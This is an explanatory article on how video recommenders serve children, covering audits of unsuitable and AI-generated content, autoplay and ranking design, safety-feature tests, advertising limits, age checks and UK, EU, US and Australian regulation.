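The 1% is an assumption, but a realistic one for more serious material. Eltaher and colleagues found that videos of medium or high severity made up between about 0.2% and 1.3% of the feed on accounts set to age 13, depending on the platform and behaviour. The same rate means far more frequent encounters in a short-video feed, because thirty 20-second clips take ten minutes to watch, while thirty cartoon episodes would last a small child several days.

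The calculation assumes that one unsuitable video doesn't change the chance that the next is unsuitable, but recommenders choose videos partly by what the viewer has just watched. At a rate of 1%, a session of 30 videos contains 0.3 unsuitable ones on average. If these came in groups of five, only 6% of sessions would contain any (0.3 ÷ 5), but a child in one of those sessions would see five. This grouping wouldn't change the average rate, but most children would be better off and a few would be much worse off.

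An audit that reports only an average can't show whether a 1% rate means that all children occasionally see an unsuitable video or that a few children see them often. To find out, researchers would need to publish the results for each account and the order in which the videos appeared, and to run many more than two accounts of each kind.

At that rate, a child who watched 20 videos a day for a month would almost certainly see at least one that adults consider unsuitable, but only about a quarter of the children in Ofcom's survey reported something upsetting over a similar period.

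### AI-generated videos

These audits can't show how much of what children receive is AI-generated. Radesky and colleagues collected their images in January 2022, and Xue and colleagues studied videos from spring 2023, both before the craze for Italian Brainrot. Zhou and colleagues' categories are more recent, but they group videos by the harm they might do, regardless of whether a person filmed them or a computer made them.

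Eltaher and colleagues included AI-generated media in their framework under misinformation, where it meant manipulated content such as deepfakes. Misinformation of every kind made up at most 1% of what the 13-year-old accounts saw. That figure does not show how many AI-generated videos were in the feeds, because the category would exclude an AI-generated crocodile that nobody mistakes for news, or a badly made AI nursery rhyme that teaches a toddler the wrong colours.

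The closest evidence published in 2026 is the Italian classroom survey, in which nearly all the pupils knew the brainrot videos. The survey doesn't show how much of a feed these videos make up, and the pupils were much older than toddlers, who are least able to tell that a video makes no sense.

To measure how often recommenders show children unsuitable AI-generated videos, researchers would have to code each recommended video separately for whether AI generated it and whether it suits the child's age. Combining the two would count a harmless AI-generated lullaby as unsuitable, and would blame AI for the unsuitability of a violent video that would be just as unsuitable if drawn by hand. AI-generated videos are also getting harder to recognise by eye, so an audit would need to report how often its coders were right about videos whose origin could be checked.

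## Designing and regulating recommenders for children

A platform can change when the next video starts, which videos the recommender may choose from, how it ranks them, what children can find out and control, and which advertising reaches them. Each change helps with a different problem. For example, turning off autoplay makes it easier to stop watching but doesn't keep children from seeing a frightening preview image.

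Regulators in the UK and the EU mostly recommend such measures and leave platforms some choice of method. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to children, and Ofcom's codes of practice describe steps that would meet those duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly describe steps for complying with the Digital Services Act. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms protect minors well enough.

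### Autoplay off by default

When autoplay is off, playback pauses after each video until the child taps to see another. Preschoolers in the Coco's Videos experiment often put the tablet away during such a pause. Children in the middle of a series can still tap the next episode or turn autoplay back on.

The experiment compared versions of an app with and without autoplay, so it can't show how many children would keep a default setting. Many probably would, since most of the children in the UK YouTube interviews didn't know how to turn autoplay off.

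Turning autoplay off by default doesn't help in a short-video feed, so platforms use reminders instead. By default, YouTube shows users under 18 a full-screen reminder to take a break every 60 minutes and another at bedtime, which it sets at 10pm. Teenagers can ignore these, as 18-year-old Ben does with his TikTok notification.

With autoplay off, children have to make an extra tap. Platforms may lose money, because children who stop sooner see fewer advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) reports, based on internal YouTube documents, that the company dropped sleep-safety features because of a low return on investment. The group campaigns for tougher laws, so its summary isn't neutral.

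When YouTube announced its 2021 defaults for teenagers, critics wanted autoplay off by default for all videos, according to Next TV's *Google's Teen, Kid Targeted Changes Not Enough for Critics*. The EU guidelines now recommend turning it off by default for minors. Ofcom's codes focus on harmful content and don't cover autoplay. But the UK government is considering overnight curfews and breaks in infinite scrolling, according to *UK*, a news item in Community Practitioner.

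### A reviewed pool of videos

A recommender can't suggest a video that has been left out of its pool, even one that children would watch for a long time. YouTube Kids, launched in 2015, and TikTok for Younger Users, launched in 2019, both limit the pool in this way, according to the history of such products in *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2026). This addresses unsuitable videos, but it doesn't make the remaining ones any easier to stop watching.

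The best test comes from China. Zhou and colleagues turned on Youth Mode, which restricts what young users can watch, and collected 5,863 videos on Douyin and 2,688 on Kwai. They found no harmful videos. At the rates they measured in ordinary feeds (2.65% on Douyin and 3.70% on Kwai), they would have found about 155 and 99. Finding none suggests that the true rates in Youth Mode were below about one in 1,900 on Douyin and one in 900 on Kwai.

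Most teenagers don't use Youth Mode, though. In the researchers' survey of pupils at two schools, 41.5% of those aged 12 and 13 used it, falling to 30.6% at ages 16 and 17. Among those who didn't, 47% to 67% of each age group thought it unnecessary, and 31% to 45% found its videos dull or its restrictions excessive. Parental enforcement also fell with age, from 48.4% to 25.5%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that teenagers know about Youth Mode but choose not to use it. It may seem "unnecessary" to them. Over half of the 14- and 15-year-olds had seen particular kinds of harmful content, but 64.7% of that group rarely or never felt uncomfortable when they did. Some may have become used to it, as the researchers suspect, while others may have scrolled past. A 17-year-old also has good reason to be bored by a mode that suits a 12-year-old.

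Low use makes a large difference to how much a perfect filter achieves. If users and non-users would otherwise see similar videos,

reduction in harmful recommendations = share of children using the filter × share of harmful videos it blocks

Youth Mode would then cut harmful recommendations to 12- and 13-year-olds by 41.5% (0.415 × 1.00). A hypothetical filter that blocked half of the harmful videos, and that 90% of children left on because it was the default, would cut them by 45% (0.90 × 0.50).

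A pool also needs people to review videos, and it will leave out many that children would enjoy or learn from. Relying on creators' labels would be cheaper but less safe. Fairplay (2026), a US campaign group, complained to YouTube about channels that aimed low-quality AI-generated videos at children without using the "made for kids" label. Some of the videos had tags such as "#familyfun", and some showed polar bears and reindeer infected with parasites under tags about animal rescue.

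Neither Ofcom's codes nor the EU guidelines require platforms to build a separate pool for children, but the UK government encourages it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) on its planned social media ban describes safe, educational spaces for children as an opportunity for platforms.

### Ranking that counts unsuitability

A platform can also leave a video in the pool but make it less likely to play. In the invented example from the start, the recommender ranked three videos by how long a child would probably watch them, and a strange clip came first. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts videos into categories, now estimates the chance that each video is unsuitable for a child of that age. The recommender subtracts a penalty:

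new score = old score − 5 × chance that the video is unsuitable

| Invented candidate | Old score | Chance it is unsuitable | Penalty | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A craft video | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| A familiar gamer | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| A strange clip | 2.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The gamer's video now plays instead of the clip, which cuts the platform's expected viewing time from 2.5 minutes to 1.8, or by 28%.

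The weight of 5 is a value judgement that a video certain to be unsuitable should lose as many points as five minutes of viewing would earn. Any weight above about 3.9 would put the gamer ahead of the clip, but only a weight above 100 would put the craft video first. A very high weight favours whichever video the classifier rates safest, even if hardly any child wants to watch it. Platforms set these weights themselves, and neither Ofcom nor the European Commission prescribes a number. Parents could reasonably disagree about the right weight, since a child who enjoys ghost stories may need a lower one than a child who has nightmares.

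The result also depends on the classifier. If it underestimates the chance that the clip is unsuitable, putting it at 0.15, the clip scores 1.75 and plays after all. A false alarm about the gamer can also make the clip play. If he mentions a horror game and the classifier raises the chance that his video is unsuitable from 0.02 to 0.07, his score falls to 1.45, below the clip's unchanged score.

Some creators cause such errors on purpose. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,755 harmful videos by hand and found that about 11% disguised their meaning with jokes, euphemisms or positive framing, such as calling self-harm "dimple art". About 23% added distractions, including irrelevant slogans and face filters that hid cigarettes. Disguised videos were more likely to stay online through their first month.

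A penalty works better for mildly unsuitable videos than for dangerous ones. In the example, a video that is certain to be unsuitable but has an old score of 7 would still come first, because the penalty only lowers its score to 2. Ofcom's children's code deals with this by recommending that platforms keep pornography and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds altogether. Platforms can give other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominence.

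### Have the codes reduced harmful recommendations?

The child-safety duties in the UK's Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. The Act requires Ofcom to report on content harmful to children at least every three years, and the first report, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), came out in October 2026. It covers the duties' first nine months, during which the share of children encountering harmful content did not change significantly, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

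In Ofcom's late-2025 survey, 73% of children recalled seeing harmful content. This is disappointing, but the measure could miss some improvements. If encounters with harmful content were spread randomly among children, halving them would cut the share to about 48% (1 − √0.27), and Ofcom would have noticed. But if most of the 73% saw dozens of harmful posts each, nearly all of them would still see at least one after the number was halved. Ofcom would need to count how often children see such content to rule this out.

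China's crackdown on content harmful to teenagers in September 2025 had a clearer effect. Zhou and colleagues followed two test accounts and found that harmful videos fell from 14.64% and 12.92% of recommendations in July to 2.90% and 3.14% by October, and stayed below 4% in December. Platforms probably achieved part of this fall by deleting videos, so it doesn't show that changing the ranking works. Only 38% of the harmful videos found on Kwai in June were still online in January, compared with 96% of those found in October.

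Recommenders can treat younger and older users differently. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, with accounts representing 13-year-old girls and 23-year-old women. TikTok showed less sexually explicit content to the younger accounts, while Instagram Reels showed similarly suggestive videos to both.

Ofcom is now strengthening its codes and enforcing the existing duties. In July 2026 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok does enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*). On 16 November it submitted changes to four codes, along with a new code on technology for finding illegal material (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026, *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of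 Practice*). The minister responsible told Parliament that the updates include action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The changes are still drafts, and because most videos that upset children are legal, removing illegal content from feeds will affect only the worst material.

### Passing an audit without reducing harm

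A regulator could limit how much harmful content a recommender shows instead of choosing the weight in a ranking formula. Ofcom has proposed that platforms collect safety measurements when they test changes to their recommenders. Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* that a platform could get better results on such measurements without making children safer.

The argument relies on the fact that a platform can often show the same video with a different caption, preview image or summary, and a classifier may score one version as much less harmful than another. Suppose half of a feed is a harmful clip that scores 0.85, while everything else scores zero. The average is 0.425, so the platform fails an audit with a limit of 0.20. If it switches to a caption that lowers the clip's score to 0.10, the average drops to 0.05 and the platform passes, even though half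 of the feed is still the same harmful clip.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping all versions of a video and giving each one the highest score in its group. The blander caption would then score 0.85 as well. If no harmful group scores below 0.85, the most harmful content a passing feed could contain is

limit ÷ lowest score of any harmful group = 0.20 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 24%

Without the repair, the same calculation uses the lowest score of any single version, 0.10, and gives 200%. That is no limit at all.

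The evidence comes from invented catalogues and mathematical proof, so it shows a weakness in a kind of audit and doesn't show that any platform has cheated. The guarantee also depends on auditors grouping versions correctly, and two versions of a children's video may not be equally harmful. Replacing a frightening preview image with a calm one makes no difference to a child who plays the video, but it helps the many who only scroll past. An auditor who ignored the change would discourage this improvement.

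### Explanations and controls children can use

A platform could help children who wonder why a video appeared by adding a short explanation, such as "because you watched Minecraft", and a button to see fewer videos like it.

*A call to action*, by Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, describes 25 two-hour "youth juries" in which 260 young people in the English Midlands, mostly teenagers, discussed algorithms. Participants wanted to know what data platforms collected, who used it and why. But they didn't think explanations were enough, and also asked for more control over their data and more regulation. The sessions began by teaching them about algorithms, so they may have become more critical than teenagers who hadn't attended.

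Explaining recommendations can also make people more willing to accept them, according to earlier research cited by Portillo and colleagues. An explanation that mentions only a child's interests could do this by confirming the view of the recommender as a service and leaving out that the platform benefits from longer viewing.

The controls may not do much. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* drew on 22,722 volunteers and nearly 568 million videos, and found that buttons such as "Dislike" and "Not interested" did not effectively prevent unwanted recommendations on YouTube. The volunteers were general users, and the buttons may have improved in the few years since the study. If they still don't work, children who press one after an upsetting video could reasonably conclude that complaining is pointless.

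The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to describe the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use a profile of the viewer. The EU guidelines go further for minors by recommending that platforms give more weight to what children say they want than to their behaviour. Ofcom's code recommends that large platforms that pose several risks to children let them give negative feedback on recommended content. The main drawback of these measures is that they require effort from the child.

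### The test of 86 safety features

In June 2026 Lexie Matsumoto, Laura Edelson and three colleagues published *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a test of 86 safety features that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had advertised for young users. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reports that the testing took seven months and had support from the Heat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for child safety online.

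The researchers set up accounts for children and for adults aged 25 or over. They checked whether a child using the platform normally would come across each feature, whether a teenager could get around it and whether an adult could bypass limits on contacting children. A feature passed only if it worked as the company claimed and children could realistically find and use it.

Of the 86 features, 35 passed and 51 failed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 34 of the failed features did not work or were trivially easy to get around, and 12 of these were also hard to find. Another eight failed only because they were hard to find, and the researchers could not get the remaining nine to appear at all. The failure rates below come from Duffy's CNN report, *More than half of social media child safety features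 aren’t working*.

| Platform | Features tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 29 | 66% |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% |
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% |

These rates correspond to 19, 12, 12 and 8 failures, a total of 51. Northeastern's article lists 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, which would make the total 50, so Duffy's rates are probably correct.

The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes tests of safety features, many of which dealt with messages, searches or bullying. Only one in three of the features meant to curb compulsive use, such as break reminders and time limits, passed. When a teenager's account reached a 60-minute limit on short videos, YouTube offered a link to change the limit and an option to ignore it for the day.

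The companies largely disputed the findings. YouTube said parents can set limits that children can't bypass, and that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts felt more confident about what their child was watching. TikTok said its own review showed that its features were working. Snapchat objected that the researchers, unlike typical users, had deliberately tried to get around protections. Meta, which owns Instagram, called the report "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some features seemed to be missing only because nothing had triggered them.

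Some of these objections are fair. The researchers didn't test parental controls, so their results don't show how well families can protect children by using them. They also counted a reminder as a failure if teenagers could dismiss it, even though it may persuade some of them to stop. The 59% failure rate therefore measures how many features fell short of the researchers' standard, not how much harm platforms fail to prevent. Snapchat's objection is weaker, because teenagers do try to get around limits and a safety feature should allow for that.

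The New York Times repeated many of the tests and got the same results. By late June, TikTok had stopped suggesting harmful searches to a teenage test account, but the account's suggested content still filled up with posts celebrating extreme thinness after a few searches about dieting.

Features that didn't depend on children doing anything worked better. Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default. TikTok sent under-13s to a view-only version without search or messaging, and stopped them from trying again on the same device with an earlier birthdate. Edelson concluded that safe defaults work very well, as does removing a risky service for the youngest users instead of trying to restrict it.

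LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) finds that the most common safety changes by the largest platforms (Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat) shifted from protective defaults between 2017 and 2024 to tools for users, such as parental controls, between 2024 and 2026. There is little independently audited evidence on whether these tools work or how many families use them.

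Platforms' announcements don't fill this gap. Ma and colleagues analysed 352 press releases and safety articles from 2019 to 2024 and found a lack of evidence that the advertised features reduced risks. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) also reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* and found that most of the protections described were only proposals. Researchers had built few of them and evaluated even fewer, and the evaluations often tested whether the software worked rather than whether it protected anyone.

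### Limits on advertising

Advertising rules address promotions that children don't recognise or can't resist. A platform can stop using children's data to choose advertisements, ban advertisements for particular products, require creators to label promotions, or keep sponsored videos out of children's feeds.

The audit of TikTok in Germany suggests how much each limit would achieve. The three teenage accounts received 265 promotions. A complete ban on advertisements bought from TikTok would have removed only 28 of them, or 11%. Filtering out everything that creators and brands had labelled would have removed another 14, or 5%. Neither measure would have removed the other 223, which were unlabelled.

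Filtering out labelled promotions would also penalise honest creators, since those who disclosed a sponsorship would lose viewers to those who did not. To avoid this, a platform would have to detect unlabelled promotions too, using software that still makes many mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged an unsponsored toy review as an advertisement, the reviewer would lose viewers unfairly.

Advertising pays for videos that families watch for free. If children's videos earned less, some creators would make fewer of them or move to subscriptions, which poorer families could not afford. Others might rely more on sponsorship, which children find harder to recognise.

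The law is stricter about data than about persuasion. The EU bans profiling minors for advertising, and the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a company collects personal information from children under 13. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined YouTube for breaking the US law, as Ma and colleagues note. Neither rule stops a recommender from showing a child a video in which a favourite YouTuber praises a paying sponsor.

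### Age limits in Australia and the UK

Some governments have decided to keep younger teenagers off the platforms. Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms, including YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. It has since doubled the maximum penalty for companies that don't comply, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*.

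The Australian law restricts accounts, so children can still watch YouTube without signing in. This could undo some of the other protections, because a signed-out child has no registered age and YouTube can't apply a teenager's autoplay default or a parent's limits on Shorts. Nearly half of the children in the UK YouTube interviews already watched without signing in.

The UK plans to follow Australia's model and to include YouTube in its ban. The government intends to present the first regulations to Parliament before the end of 2026 and bring the ban into force in spring 2027. Learning and messaging services would stay available, and 16- and 17-year-olds could still use social media, with livestreaming and contact from strangers off by default.

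If the UK ban also allowed signed-out viewing, the children it covered would still need safer recommendations. An age limit could reduce personalised feeds, because a recommender has less data about viewers without accounts, but it wouldn't make the videos on YouTube more suitable for children.

### US laws and court rulings

The US has no national law on children's feeds. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act in June 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design*. The bill draws on an earlier proposal but drops its duty of care, which would have required companies to reduce harm to children. Some states have passed their own laws. In July, Nebraska began enforcing a law that requires built-in safeguards for minors, and Idaho passed one this year that restricts addictive features for children.

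Such laws raise the question of whether a platform's choice of videos is speech protected by the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that platforms exercise free speech when they select posts according to their own standards. It left open whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors personalised "addictive feeds" without parental consent. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to block those provisions because NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had not shown that the provisions were unconstitutional in general. The court left room for individual companies to challenge how the law applied to their own feeds.

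Lawsuits over harm also put pressure on platforms. Duffy reports that YouTube and Meta were found liable in 2026 for intentionally addicting and harming young people, and that both companies dispute thousands of similar claims. Damages give companies a reason to change their designs but don't specify how. Settlements can require specific changes, but Edelson, in *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?*, doubts that some of those Meta accepted in August 2026 will reduce harm.

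### The case against restrictions

Restrictions can take away videos that children find useful. In Livity's *The Future Report* (2026), a survey of European teenagers that Google supported, 74% said they used YouTube to learn something new for school and 71% to learn for fun or outside school. Google has an interest in this result, and the survey doesn't show how many could have learned the same things elsewhere. But teenagers who need help with maths homework late in the evening would probably miss these videos.

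The UK government says it doesn't intend its social media ban for children to cover dedicated educational platforms. This may not help much with YouTube, which hosts both chemistry lessons and prank videos. *The UK social media ban for children*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that it is unclear how exemptions will work for services that form part of a social media platform.

Children's autonomy also matters, and more so as they get older. A 15-year-old may want videos about sexuality, religion or mental health that their parents would not choose. A strict classifier could hide these along with harmful videos, and the teenager might never know. Saha and colleagues cite researchers who argue that restrictive protection undermines young people's autonomy and trust, and who favour designs that let them help manage their own safety. An autoplay default is much easier to defend on these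 grounds than a ban, because the child can still watch the same videos.

Age checks create a privacy problem for everyone. In *License to Scroll*, written for the digital rights group Fight for the Future, Suleiman (2025) objects to YouTube estimating people's ages from their searches and viewing history. She says adults it mistakes for children can correct the error only by providing a credit card or government ID. To treat children differently, a platform needs some idea of who is a child, but studying everyone's viewing to find out means collecting a lot of sensitive information.

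Even a fairly accurate check makes many mistakes when most users are adults. Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 16. Its check recognises 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- It correctly flags 90,000 children and misses 10,000.
- It wrongly flags 45,000 people who are 16 or over.
- One in three of the people it flags is therefore old enough to use the platform.

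A stricter age check would catch more children but also flag more adults. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom has backed four methods of checking age and that many adults will have to use one. The government expects many others to avoid a new check, for example because their account is more than 16 years old or linked to a credit card. Checks may also fail to keep children out. CMS reports that a substantial number of young Australians still use social media accounts, some of them through VPNs, which can disguise a user's location.

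Some people think these decisions belong to parents, who know whether their child has nightmares, needs YouTube for homework or can be trusted to stop after one episode. Some evidence suggests that parents' involvement helps. Ma and colleagues cite research on YouTube controls that let parents limit subjects such as war and drugs. The controls reduced children's exposure to inappropriate videos and led to more discussion between parents and children.

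Parents can use only the controls they know about and have time to set up. YouTube's figure of 84% comes from parents who had already used supervised accounts, so it leaves out families who never found them. Safer defaults would help those families and still let others choose differently. A parent can turn autoplay back on for a child who handles it well, whereas Australian law doesn't let parents give a 14-year-old permission to have a YouTube account.

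Many parents would accept that loss of choice. Nine in ten parents in the UK government's 2026 consultation supported a ban for under-16s, although people with strong opinions are more likely to respond. A ban can also help parents who already say no, because their child is no longer the only one in the class without an account.
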